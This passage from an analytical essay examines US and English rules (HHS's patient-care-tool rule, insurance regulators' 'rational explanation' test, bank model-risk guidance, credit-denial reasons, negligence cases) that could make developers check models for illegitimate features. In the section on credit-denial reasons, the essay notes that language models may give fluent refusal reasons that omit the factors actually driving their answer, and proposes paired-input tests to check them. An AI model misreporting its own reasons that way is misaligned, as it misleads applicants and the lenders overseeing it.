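| Response | Measure GFR directly if the multiplier would decide whether a patient can join the waiting list |

Part of Zanna and colleagues' framework could support a legal duty, though they do not propose one. A court or regulator can check whether a developer wrote down its causal assumptions and considered a published rival account. The developer could comply without knowing which account was true. Proportionality is vaguer, and the framework sets no numerical thresholds, but courts already apply a standard of reasonable care without them.

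Deciding which rival accounts a developer must consider is harder, and Zanna and colleagues concede that they have no general rule for it. Specialists who were confident about muscle mass in 2009 might have listed no rivals. A duty to complete the card would therefore be of little use unless outsiders could challenge its contents, a role the framework gives to auditors, domain experts and affected people.

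A developer could also mark every awkward question "unresolved" and release the model anyway. Zanna and colleagues foresee that institutions may use uncertainty to delay corrections, and ask analysts to specify what further evidence would help. A legal duty would also have to require interim steps, such as adding an independent measurement wherever the disputed feature would change the decision. Nobody has yet tested whether these cards change what institutions do.

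### A duty to look for suspect inputs

American health law already requires some institutions to look for inputs like the kidney multiplier. The regulation is 45 CFR 92.210, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2024 under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. It applies to health programmes that receive federal money through HHS, including most hospitals and many insurers, as well as to programmes that HHS runs and to the health insurance exchanges. eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024) gives its three parts:

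- A covered organisation must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of patient care decision support tools.
- It has an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify uses of such tools with "input variables or factors that measure" any of these traits.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

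The first part took effect in July 2024, and organisations had to comply with the other two from May 2025. The rule covers tools whether or not they are automated, so it applies to an equation or a paper flowchart as well as a neural network.

A hospital's duty to identify tools is broad enough to cover the 2021 kidney equation, which has no race term but includes age and sex. It would also cover the Pittsburgh pneumonia model because of age, and arguably because of asthma, which can be a disability if it is severe enough. A hospital that listed every such tool would have a long list and would need to decide which ones deserved attention.

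### What counts as reasonable

The regulation does not define reasonable efforts. The HHS Office for Civil Rights explained its approach in a letter to health organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). To identify risks, an organisation might read the medical literature, consult registries of AI tools or ask vendors which inputs their products use. The office judges each case separately and expects more of a large hospital with an IT department than of a small practice. It may also consider what information was available at the time, whether the organisation used the tool as its developer intended, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools.

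Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024) adds that a hospital need not obtain a tool's training data. But the hospital should consult public sources or ask the developer if it has reason to believe that the tool uses one of the listed traits, or should know that the tool could discriminate.

The letter uses the race-adjusted kidney equation as an example. Because the equation's effects are public knowledge, a hospital that uses it must try to reduce the risk of discrimination. The hospital can switch to an equation without race, or keep the old one and ensure that Black patients do not lose referrals or places on the transplant list because of it. For other tools, the office suggests training staff, letting them override the output, and auditing the tools' results in practice. The office regards race as more suspect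 than age, which more often has a sound clinical purpose.

One suggestion amounts to a paired-input test. Before using a tool, a hospital could check whether changing only the patient's recorded race, sex or other listed trait changes the output. For the 2009 equation, this would take a few minutes and show that race affects the output, but the hospital would still have to find out why.

The letter dates from the last days of the Biden administration, and the office may now weigh these factors differently.

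### What the rule leaves out

The rule applies to covered organisations that use a tool, including a hospital that develops its own model. It does not apply to a software company unless the company is itself a covered organisation. Developers may still feel some pressure to disclose their inputs, since the letter suggests that hospitals could prefer vendors who do.

The duty to identify tools also does not cover recording artefacts. A hospital's metal marker on an X-ray does not measure any of the six traits, even if it makes the model's predictions badly wrong, and neither does an antibiotic order in a sepsis model.

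Hidden proxies are a more serious gap, because they can produce the discrimination that the rule is meant to prevent. The software that used cost as a proxy for medical need did not have race as an input, so race would not have triggered the duty to identify the software. An X-ray network can infer a patient's sex from the pixels without a field for sex. The general ban on discrimination may still apply to such tools, but a hospital would first have to notice the unequal results. The letter is slightly broader than the regulation here, since it also discusses pulse oximeters, which can overestimate blood oxygen in patients with darker skin even without race as an input.

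According to Crowell & Moring, the rule does not cover tools for billing, scheduling or other administration. It also does not require anyone to explain why a variable predicts the outcome, though some insurance regulators do.

### Is it still in force?

On 22 October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 regulations that extended sex discrimination to gender identity. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include Section 92.210, and confirms that the rest remain in force. A Texas court had separately postponed all of the regulations in Texas and Montana, according to the insurance broker Hylant.

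A change in July 2026 could weaken the general ban. HHS removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Such liability applies when a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others, even without proof of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) notes that the change is limited to Title VI. However, section 1557 borrows some of its prohibited grounds from Title VI, so it is uncertain how far HHS will still pursue a tool that disadvantages Black patients without using race as an input. The duty to identify tools is less likely to be affected, because it depends on a tool's inputs, not its effects.

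Hospitals may also find it harder to learn what those inputs are. Since January 2025, certified medical records software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 kinds of information about the tool, including its training data and validation (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that a new federal rule eliminates these "model cards". The changes take effect between late December 2026 and 1 January 2027, according to the rule itself, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

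This could also lower what the civil rights office expects of hospitals, because one factor it considers is whether the developer supplied information about the tool. A hospital can still require a list of inputs as a condition of purchase, or run its own paired-input tests.

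## Insurance and banking rules that ask why a variable predicts

American insurance regulators can ask an insurer to explain why a variable predicts losses, while the federal rule on patient care tools does not require hospitals to give such an explanation. States regulate most insurance, and their laws typically prohibit rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. An insurer that wants to charge some drivers more than others usually has to file its rating plan and supporting evidence with the state regulator.

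State regulators coordinate their work through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). In 2020, its committees adopted *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models*, a white paper on how to review the statistical models behind rating plans for car and home insurance. The paper tells reviewers to look for a "rational explanation" of each variable, meaning a plausible account of how the variable relates to real circumstances or behaviour that contribute to losses, in terms an ordinary customer could follow. The explanation need not prove causation, but it should give enough confidence that the variable is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary".

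The commissioners had two uses for such an explanation. A regulator can repeat it to a customer, legislator or journalist who challenges an approved rate. It also makes the correlation less likely to be spurious, temporary or confined to the insurer's own data, which are the same risks that arise when an X-ray model relies on a hospital's tag.

### How reviewers read a car insurer's model

Most of the models behind car and home insurance rates are generalised linear models. In a common version, the model adds up a contribution from each variable to get the logarithm of the expected cost:

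log(expected cost) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact about the driver or the car, and each β is a weight that the insurer estimates from past claims. Because the sum is the logarithm of the expected cost, each variable multiplies that cost. Suppose the base cost is $800 a year, a recent crash has a weight of 0.22, and keeping the car in a garage has a weight of −0.105. The crash multiplies the cost by about 1.25 and the garage multiplies it by about 0.9, so the expected cost for a driver with both is about $900 a year. A reviewer can examine these factors one at a time, much as the physician examined the curves of the pneumonia model.

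The NAIC sorts its questions into four levels. Reviewers of all but the most basic models should get a general account of how the rating variables relate to losses. If earlier answers leave concerns unresolved, and only then, they ask why an increase in each variable should raise or lower losses. An insurer that has no answer can expect closer scrutiny of the variable, but the NAIC does not tell reviewers to reject the variable.

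The direction of an effect gets special attention. NAIC gives the example of an attribute that has a factor of 0.7 when the insurer looks at it alone, and 1.25 when the model takes the other variables into account. A reversal like this can be genuine. Suppose that cars without automatic braking cost 25% more to insure than similar cars that have it, but that their owners tend to drive less:

| | Low-mileage drivers | High-mileage drivers | Share with low mileage | Average cost |
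|---|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | $400 | $1,000 | 30% | $820 |
| Without automatic braking | $500 | $1,250 | 90% | $575 |

On average, the cars without automatic braking cost 0.7 times as much as the cars with it, because mileage confounds the comparison. An insurer that showed its reviewer this table would have explained the reversal. Asking why asthma would lower the risk of death would have exposed the fault in the pneumonia model.

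NAIC also warns reviewers about data dredging, which means testing many variables and reporting only those that look significant. Statisticians measure significance with a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a pattern at least as strong. A p-value of 0.001 is impressive if the insurer tested only one variable. But if it tested 1,000 independent variables unrelated to losses, the probability that at least one would reach 0.001 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. A reviewer therefore cannot judge a p-value without knowing how many variables the insurer tried and discarded. Yet NAIC puts the list of discarded variables at its fourth level, for cases that raise serious concerns.

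The white paper is advice, and each state decides how much of it to follow. Many states employ no actuaries, so NAIC's staff help them review models. The staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting a model or any variable in it, according to a manual for these reviews (NAIC, 2025). The original questions apply only partly to neural networks and other complex models, for which NAIC has since added appendices.

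### The actuaries' own standard

Actuaries estimate insurers' risks and help set their prices. ASOP 12, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), guides American actuaries in choosing the characteristics that sort people into risk groups. It accepts a correlation with past or reasonably anticipated experience as enough to demonstrate a relationship, and states that an actuary need not establish cause and effect. It calls rates fair if the differences between them reflect material differences in expected cost.

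In September 2023, the Actuarial Standards Board approved a draft revision, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, for public comment. The draft has no separate section on causality and uses almost the same words as the insurance commissioners.

| | Standard of 2005 | Draft of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Link between characteristic and outcome | Correlation is enough | The actuary should have a rational explanation that the link is not obscure, irrelevant or arbitrary |
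| Proof of causation | Not necessary | Not required |
| Missing evidence | The actuary may sometimes infer a link without demonstrating it | The actuary may select characteristics by professional judgement |
| Unintended bias | No separate section | The actuary should consider it where the assignment calls for it |

An actuary working under the draft could no longer defend a variable by pointing to the correlation alone, but the change is limited because an actuary who lacked clear evidence could still rely on professional judgement. The draft would also extend to selecting, evaluating or giving an opinion on part of a classification system, as the head of the drafting group explained in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Proposed Revisions to ASOP No. 12* (2024). An actuary who approved a model built by data scientists would then clearly have to ask for the explanation.

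The comment period ended on 1 May 2024, but the Actuarial Standards Board does not seem to have adopted the draft. Its *ASB 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a task force still working on the revision during 2025. In June 2026, the Board's list of standards still gave ASOP 12 an effective date of 1 May 2006, the date of the 2005 version. If a court treated professional standards as evidence of reasonable care, the actuaries' current standard would therefore help a developer who relied on correlation.

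### New York's circular letter

New York went further in July 2024. Its Department of Financial Services, which had challenged UnitedHealth over the cost-prediction software five years earlier, issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7 on insurers' use of AI and outside consumer data to accept customers and set prices. The department expects an insurer to show that each variable has a clear, statistically significant and "rational" relationship to the customer's risk, and that the relationship is not unfairly discriminatory. A strong correlation alone does not meet these requirements.

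The insurer must also check whether its system disproportionately affects protected groups. If it does, the insurer has to find a legitimate explanation and look for a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose. It cannot rely on a vendor's assurance alone that a product is fair. A circular letter is the department's reading of existing insurance law rather than a new statute, but an insurer that ignores it risks a dispute with its regulator.

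### Poor eyesight and poor credit

Seriously impaired vision easily passes the test for a rational explanation because a driver who cannot see a cyclist is more likely to hit one. The link and its expected direction are clear without statistics. The Actuarial Standards Board uses uncorrected poor vision as an example of when an actuary may infer a link without demonstrating it.

Credit history is much harder to explain. Many American car insurers use a score that they or a vendor calculate from a customer's debts, late payments and other credit records. The Federal Trade Commission studied these scores in 2007 and found that they predicted losses under car policies. It also found that Black and Hispanic consumers had lower scores on average. Researchers had suggested several reasons for the link with losses, but the commission did not have enough evidence to say which, if any, was right.

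An insurer could give at least three explanations for why credit history predicts claims. People who are careful with money may also be careful on the road. People who are short of money may put off replacing worn brakes. Or they may have no more accidents than anyone else, but claim for small repairs that a richer driver would pay for out of pocket. All three are plausible and easy to follow, so credit history would probably pass too.

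That is a weakness of the test, because people are good at explaining results they have already seen. If drivers with poor credit had turned out to cost less, an insurer could have said that they drive less to save money. An explanation is more convincing if the insurer wrote down the expected direction before fitting the model. The stories also lead to different predictions that an insurer could check, much as Eulig proposed for AI agents' explanations. If poor credit only makes people more willing to claim, it should predict claims for damage to their own cars much better than claims that injured strangers bring against them.

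Reviewers also face a practical problem because a credit score is itself a model's output. The NAIC tells them to ask which variables go into any such score and to review it as they would the main model, but concedes that they may not be able to get the credit records needed to reproduce a customer's score. Explaining why the score predicts losses also does not settle whether insurers should use it. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts do not let car insurers set rates by credit history, however well it predicts losses.

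Applied to the medical cases, the same test would have had mixed results.

| Feature | Plausible link to the outcome? | Effect in the expected direction? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital's tag on an X-ray | No | Nobody would expect an effect |
| Asthma in the pneumonia model | Yes | No, the model scored it as protective |
| Antibiotics in the first Epic sepsis model | Yes, doctors order them for infections | Yes |
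| Race in the 2009 kidney equation | Yes, according to specialists at the time | Yes |

Asking why a variable predicts would have caught the first two features and missed the other two. To catch the antibiotics, a reviewer would also have had to ask when the information became available. The question can also miss a model that predicts the wrong target. Future cost is the right target for an insurer setting prices, and most of the variables that predict it have a rational explanation. Only a reviewer who asked what a hospital wanted the scores for would have objected to the cost-prediction software.

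### The insurers' objection

In March 2020, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC), a trade association, attacked an earlier draft of the commissioners' white paper. It argued that courts judge a rating factor's fairness by how accurately it predicts losses, and that they have refused to require a causal connection. On this reading, rates that match expected losses are lawful unless a legislature has banned or limited a particular factor. NAMIC accused the commissioners of using a white paper to add causation and intuitiveness requirements to the law without a statute or formal rulemaking.

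The actuaries' standard supported NAMIC's position. To show that correlation is the basis of actuarial justification, NAMIC quoted a passage from the 2005 version of ASOP 12. That passage would carry much less weight if the Board adopted the draft. NAMIC also argued that the line between causal and non-causal variables is ambiguous. This is a fair point about credit history, because a score might reflect a driver's caution, lack of money and willingness to claim all at once.

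R Street, a free-market think tank, argued against intuition more directly. Commenting on the June 2020 draft, it pointed out that sound, statistically significant variables may be counter-intuitive. It welcomed the commissioners' earlier decision to ask insurers to show a "rational" relationship between a variable and cost, instead of the "logical and intuitive" one they had originally wanted.

In the final text of the white paper, NAIC also answers the complaint that the commissioners were rewriting the law. It states that nothing in the paper is intended to change the legal standards for approving rates, or could do so. It adds that a reviewer may consider possible causes, but that proof of causation is "neither practical nor expected". NAIC left guidance on the importance of causality versus correlation for another time. Because the white paper leaves the legal standards unchanged, a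 regulator who refused an accurate rate only because nobody could explain one of its variables would have to find support for the refusal in state law. The white paper's practical force comes from the extra questions, which can delay approval when insurers want to get new rates to market quickly.

The American Academy of Actuaries objected more mildly that "rational explanation" was less precise than a requirement that variables be related to expected losses, and it raised the point again in a later letter. The Academy's wording is easier to apply, but if a correlation is enough to show that a variable is related to losses, reviewers are again asking only how well the model predicts.

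Suppose an insurer tests 1,000 variables, of which only 20 have a real link to losses. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real link will select about 49 of the 980 useless variables and 16 of the 20 real ones. Reviewers might then judge the selected variables for plausibility, rejecting two-thirds of the useless ones because nobody can explain them and wrongly rejecting a tenth of the real ones because they seem odd. Alternatively, the insurer could repeat the same test on new data.

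| Variables remaining | Useless | Real |
|---|---|---|
| After the first test | 49 | 16 |
| After the first test and a review for plausibility | 16 | 14 |
| After the first test and a second test on new data | 2 | 13 |

The reviewers' success rates are hypothetical, but reviewers would have to be remarkably good to match the second test. NAMIC complained that the commissioners had caricatured insurers' methods as a search for random correlations. For insurers that already test their variables on new data, a plausibility review adds little protection against chance correlations.

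A second test is much less useful for detecting a confounder. If the new data come from the same insurer in the same period, a link that depends on how that insurer finds its customers will appear in both datasets and pass both tests. Requiring an explanation can expose such a link because someone must say what connects the variable with accidents. The explanation can also suggest when the link might fail. If the only explanation for a low-risk group is that one car dealer referred careful drivers, the insurer should expect the pattern to disappear when the dealer closes.

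Insurers also have a better excuse than hospitals for relying on correlation. A car insurer predicts losses and charges for them, and its price does not usually change how well the customer drives, just as a sailor's reading of a barometer does not change the weather. Doctors who acted on the pneumonia model's predictions, however, would have changed the outcomes. If regulators can ask insurers for a plausible reason why a variable predicts losses, even though correlation is often enough in insurance, it is hard to argue that asking for one is too demanding for a model that guides treatment.

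The excuse has limits even in insurance, because customers respond to prices. If an insurer gave a discount for having few credit cards, some customers would close accounts without becoming safer drivers, and the correlation would weaken. Therefore, the Actuarial Standards Board tells actuaries to choose characteristics that people cannot easily manipulate.

### Conceptual soundness in banks

Banks also use models to set prices and judge risks, and their supervisors have long expected them to examine how the models work. In 2011, the Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risk that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Under the guidance, part of checking a model was assessing its conceptual soundness. Banks were to review the evidence for its methods and variables, and make sure that their judgements were consistent with published research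 and sound industry practice. This is close to a duty to compare a model with domain knowledge, although that knowledge need not be causal.

The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It keeps conceptual soundness as one component of validation, alongside comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes and monitoring the model in use. A bank should still assess and document a model's design, assumptions and choice of data. But the description of conceptual soundness no longer mentions published research. It also lets a bank use interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models when examining a model's theory is impractical.

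Some of these alternatives are better than others at finding an illegitimate feature. A bank might give borrowers a long payment holiday when they lose their jobs. Few of them default during the holiday, so a neural network trained on the bank's records may learn that losing a job makes a borrower safer. If the bank benchmarks the network against a logistic regression trained on the same records, both models will probably contain the error, and comparing them won't reveal it. All three kinds of readable pneumonia model likewise shared an error about asthma. An interpretability measure could reveal that job loss lowers the predicted risk, and a loan officer would see at once that something was wrong. The measure would have to be reliable, unlike the explanation maps for X-ray models.

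Other parts of the guidance would help catch such an error. The Federal Reserve warns that even a sound and accurate model can be risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose, and suggests further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. It also recommends "effective challenge," a review by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. The pneumonia model needed reviewers with the same combination of knowledge and authority. For a model from a vendor, a bank should try to understand the design and the training data, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

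The guidance is weak as a legal duty, however. It states that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Supervisors can still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound banking. The guidance also defines model risk by its financial consequences and focuses mainly on the bank's own safety. A model that rejected good borrowers for a bad reason might cost the bank very little.

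The guidance also leaves out generative and agentic AI, which the regulators describe as novel and rapidly evolving. These are the models whose reasons for a decision are hardest to establish. A bank that used a language model to assess loan applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their experiments, would have to work out suitable controls as part of its own risk management. Other kinds of AI, including an ordinary neural network that predicts defaults, remain covered.

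### What lenders must tell a rejected applicant

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, religion, age and other traits. Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognises credit-scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound". For a system to qualify, the lender must develop it from data on creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants, validate it by accepted statistical methods and revalidate it periodically. The definition does not require a causal or even a plausible link between a variable and repayment. A lender whose system qualifies may score an applicant's age, as long as it does not count against anyone aged 62 or over.

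However, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. Under the official commentary on the regulation, for example, if the age of the applicant's car was a main reason for the refusal, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender need not explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

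An insurance reviewer can ask why a car's age should predict losses, while a rejected borrower is entitled to learn only that the car's age mattered. The borrower's right is narrower but firmer, because it comes from a binding regulation. It can also expose an illegitimate feature after a loan is denied, since an applicant who learns of an odd reason can complain, or correct the record if it is wrong.

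In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, as the health department later did in its Title VI regulations. The proposal would make it harder to challenge a variable that only looks neutral, but it would not change the definition of a sound scoring system or the duty to give reasons.

The duty to give reasons is also demanding for a lender that uses a complex model, because the lender must know which features decided the case. This is fairly simple with a 12-variable scorecard. A language model can write a fluent list of reasons for any refusal, but it often leaves out factors that changed its answer, so a lender that copies the list into a letter could give the applicant false reasons. The lender could check each stated reason with a paired-input test. If the model still refuses the same application with the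 debts set to zero, debt was probably not the reason.

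## How negligence law would judge a developer who did not check

Insurance and banking regulators can question a company about its models before anyone suffers a loss. But if an X-ray model missed a patient's pneumonia, the patient would usually have to sue afterwards, and the court would decide whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If the developer had tested the model only on a random part of its own data, its obvious defence would be that other developers did the same, an argument courts have heard from other trades for more than a century.

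### Tugboats without radios

In March 1928, two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, so their crews missed weather reports that might have sent them to shelter. The case, *The T.J. Hooper*, named after one of the tugs, reached a federal appeals court in 1932. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, describe its central question as whether the owners could defend themselves by pointing to the custom of their trade. Judge Learned Hand decided that they could not, because a whole trade may be slow to adopt a new device and courts "must in the end say what is required."

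The decision was less bold than that sentence suggests, because some tugs already carried radios and Hand did not have to condemn a practice that everyone followed. He reasoned that the owners who thought a radio necessary were right and the others too slack. Radios were also cheap and fairly reliable by then.

Researchers have already checked models for illegitimate features. Zech and colleagues reported an X-ray model's results separately for each hospital in 2018, and DeGrave and colleagues swapped markers between images in 2020. A patient's lawyer could compare these researchers to the tugs that carried radios. The developer might answer that academic researchers are not part of its industry, and that a technique is not really available until ordinary developers can use it. That is a fair answer for OSCAR, a statistical method that appeared in December 2025, but a poor one for reporting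 results by hospital, which requires no new technique.

### A glaucoma test for patients under 40

American courts usually defer more to custom when they judge doctors than when they judge a commercial trade like the tug owners'. The main exception is the Washington Supreme Court's *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling, who was short-sighted, first consulted two eye specialists in 1959. For years they blamed her problems on contact lenses. They first measured the pressure in her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32, and found that she had glaucoma. She had lost nearly all her peripheral vision, and one of the doctors thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

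Experts for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. Only about one in 25,000 people that young had the disease, compared with 2% to 3% of people over 40. The jury found for the doctors, but the Washington Supreme Court held that they had been negligent as a matter of law. The pressure test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and it could have saved the patient's sight.

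The court did not put figures on this. If losing most of one's sight is valued at $1 million (an invented figure), a one in 25,000 risk amounts to an expected loss of $40 per patient, so doctors would owe patients a $10 test that reliably prevented it. This calculation leaves out false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged 2% of healthy patients, doctors would send about 500 people for further tests for each real case. Broad searches for shortcuts also produce many false alarms for each real shortcut they find.

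Justice Utter agreed with the result but thought it illogical to call doctors careless when they had taken every precaution their profession prescribed. He preferred something close to strict liability, only when a simple, well-known and harmless test gives a definitive result and the disease is treatable if doctors catch it early but irreversible otherwise.

State legislators tried to undo the decision. According to a committee report, a 1975 bill would restore the earlier standard, which required doctors to provide the care of an average practitioner. The bill originally referred to the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the version that passed referred to the skill, care and learning they "possessed". In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), a majority of the Washington Supreme Court decided that this wording left room for the *Helling* rule, since doctors may possess a skill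 they do not customarily use. Two judges objected that the majority was defeating the legislature's purpose. In *Harris v. Groth* (1983), the court again held that the legislature had enacted a standard of reasonable prudence for health care providers.

Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling*, and most states still judge doctors largely by professional custom. But the legal scholar Philip Peters argued in 2000 that courts were gradually giving custom less weight.

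*Gates* may be the more useful precedent for AI. Elisabeth Gates was 54 and severely short-sighted, which doubled her risk of glaucoma. Her first pressure reading was borderline. Her doctor looked at her optic nerves without dilating her pupils, saw nothing wrong and told her everything was all right. She returned to the clinic 12 times over the next two years and was functionally blind by the time of the case. The Washington Supreme Court pointed out that the doctor could have cheaply and safely dilated her pupils or tested her field of vision. A doctor needed to do these extra tests only when the other tests were inconclusive or had raised "a red flag of warning". The court approved instructing jurors to consider the extra tests' cost, difficulty, risk to the patient and reliability.

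Developers see red flags too, such as the suspiciously high accuracy of Schramowski's leaf-disease model, or a score like Zech's that rises only when the test pools patients from two hospitals. Under the reasoning in *Gates*, a developer who saw such a result and looked no further would be in a worse position than one who saw nothing unusual. The factors in the instruction also favour some checks over others. Swapping a marker between two images takes little work and gives a fairly clear answer, whereas explanation maps are easy to produce but unreliable.

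The court also held that the doctor should have told Gates about the abnormal reading and the further tests. That duty comes from the doctor-patient relationship, and a developer has no such relationship with the patient. But a developer who finds an odd pattern and cannot explain it has a similar reason to tell the hospital.

### Bolam and Bolitho

English law gives professionals more protection. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because his doctor gave him no muscle relaxant and did not hold him down. Doctors disagreed about both precautions. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts as proper, even if other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital. The test also applies to others with a special skill,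 so an AI developer would probably try to rely on it.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority*, a 1997 House of Lords decision, limits that protection. A nurse reported that two-year-old Patrick Bolitho was having trouble breathing, but the doctor did not come, and Patrick later suffered severe brain damage. Only a tube in his airway would have prevented the damage. The doctor said she would not have inserted one even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether she should have. The House of Lords found for the health authority, but it held that experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. It also held that a court may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, though it expected this to happen rarely.

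Under *Bolam*, a developer who skipped external validation would need an expert to testify that responsible developers also skip it. Under *Bolitho*, the expert would also have to give a defensible reason for skipping it. One such reason might be that no other hospital would share its records at a reasonable price. It is hard to think of a good reason for not reporting each hospital's results separately when the developer already has data from two hospitals.

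### Are AI developers professionals?

American developers could rely on custom more safely if courts treated them like doctors. In *AI Malpractice*, Choi (2024) argues that courts should judge an occupation by its own customs when the occupation meets three conditions. Its practitioners must use judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes must be unavoidable even with competent work, and society must need the service anyway. Without this rule, jurors would too easily blame doctors for deaths that were statistically inevitable. The rule also protects minority schools of thought, much as *Bolam* does.

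Choi thinks that ordinary software developers meet these conditions but is less sure about AI developers. AI developers set up training partly by trial and error, but they mostly choose from a narrow range of methods and can measure their errors more easily. An ordinary program may fail at any line of code, but Choi thinks a sample of inputs gives useful evidence about how a neural network will handle other inputs, because the network is a smooth mathematical function. Choi also doubted in 2024 that society depended on AI as it does on medicine or law.

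Choi therefore recommends that courts begin with strict liability. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, Choi would have them move to professional custom where experts disagree and to reasonable care where experts can agree on basic standards. Different checks for illegitimate features would then fall under different standards. A developer might have to test a medical model on patients from elsewhere, which researchers and regulators widely recommend, but could choose among interpretability methods or use none.

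The argument about smoothness does not help much with shortcuts. If every test image comes from the same hospitals as the training images, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the misleading accuracy. Choi acknowledges that test data may not represent the real world and that performance in use is often worse than in testing.

In a shorter essay, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), Choi is more sympathetic to custom and calls it arguably a better fit while practices are changing quickly. Under Choi's account of reasonable care, a developer would have to know the techniques in common use, and it could not excuse itself by showing that the whole industry lagged behind. But it would not have to adopt cutting-edge research that was not yet well established. By that measure, a developer in 2026 should know about external validation, but a court would probably forgive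 it for not using OSCAR.

Professional status would also expose developers to some claims that they now avoid. Choi points out that the usual limits on suing for purely financial loss do not apply to malpractice; clients also cannot sign away their right to bring a malpractice claim. A loan applicant whom a model wrongly refused would still have to show that the developer owed a duty to strangers, because the applicant was never the developer's client.

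Hurwitz and Lu doubt that courts will defer to AI engineers as they do to doctors, because engineers do not belong to a licensed profession that disciplines its own members. Choi considers licensing neither necessary nor sufficient, and looks to the nature of the work. Under either view, a developer has little reason to count on custom as a defence today. Hurwitz and Lu expect courts to follow *The T.J. Hooper*, while Choi would prefer strict liability, under which custom would matter even less.

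### Technical standards as evidence

A published standard can influence a case without deciding it. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technologies ranging from ladders to digital platforms. Compliance with a standard was almost never conclusive, and non-compliance was rarely enough on its own. Courts asked whether the standard applied to this defendant and this risk, whether it existed at the time, and whether an expert had applied it properly. The sample was relatively small, but the pattern agrees with what Hand wrote about custom.

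In a case over a crash, for example, the judge let the carmaker Tesla cite an engineering classification of self-driving features as evidence that its system required the driver's constant supervision. The jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

In a claim about an X-ray model, the patient's expert could cite the guidance on confounding in the 2021 machine-learning principles from FDA and its partner regulators. The principles are good evidence that a medical developer should have thought about the problem. They are weaker evidence about models from 2020, although some courts accept a later standard as proof that a precaution was feasible earlier. The expert might also mention that insurance reviewers ask why a variable predicts losses, to show that the question is practical. The defence would reply that those reviewers do not assess medical software.

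A developer might defend itself with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certificate covers procedures, so a company could earn one without finding out whether its model relies on a hospital's tag. Hurwitz and Lu found that plaintiffs often defeat evidence of compliance by showing that the standard did not address the risk that caused the injury.

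Courts may also treat a company's failure to follow its own safety practices as evidence of negligence, so a developer who promises to test for shortcuts and then skips the tests makes the patient's case easier to prove. Unfortunately, this also gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to promise very little.

Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a statute or regulation may by itself establish breach of duty, if lawmakers meant to protect people like the claimant from this kind of harm. The federal rule on patient care tools would seldom qualify, because it aims to prevent discrimination by hospitals and other health organisations. If a model misdiagnosed a patient because of a metal marker, the patient would be suing the developer over a different kind of harm.

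Much of the argument in court would be over expert testimony. Federal judges exclude testimony that lacks a reliable method, and Hurwitz and Lu found that judges often use standards to decide whether a method is reliable. An expert who relied only on an explanation map would be easy to challenge, because Adebayo and colleagues found maps that highlighted a tag the model ignored. If the expert had instead run the model on the same X-ray with and without the tag, they could show exactly how the answer changed.

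### The Hand formula applied to two checks

Judge Learned Hand set out the formula B < P × L in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. Under the formula, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) times the size of the loss (L). A developer may therefore have to run one check on a model but not another. The figures in the following example are invented.

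A developer plans to sell a chest X-ray model that hospitals will use on 100,000 patients. If the model relies on hospital marks, it will miss 500 ill patients whom a sound model would have found. Doctors will notice 400 of these errors. The other 100 patients will each suffer a loss of $50,000, for a total of $5 million.

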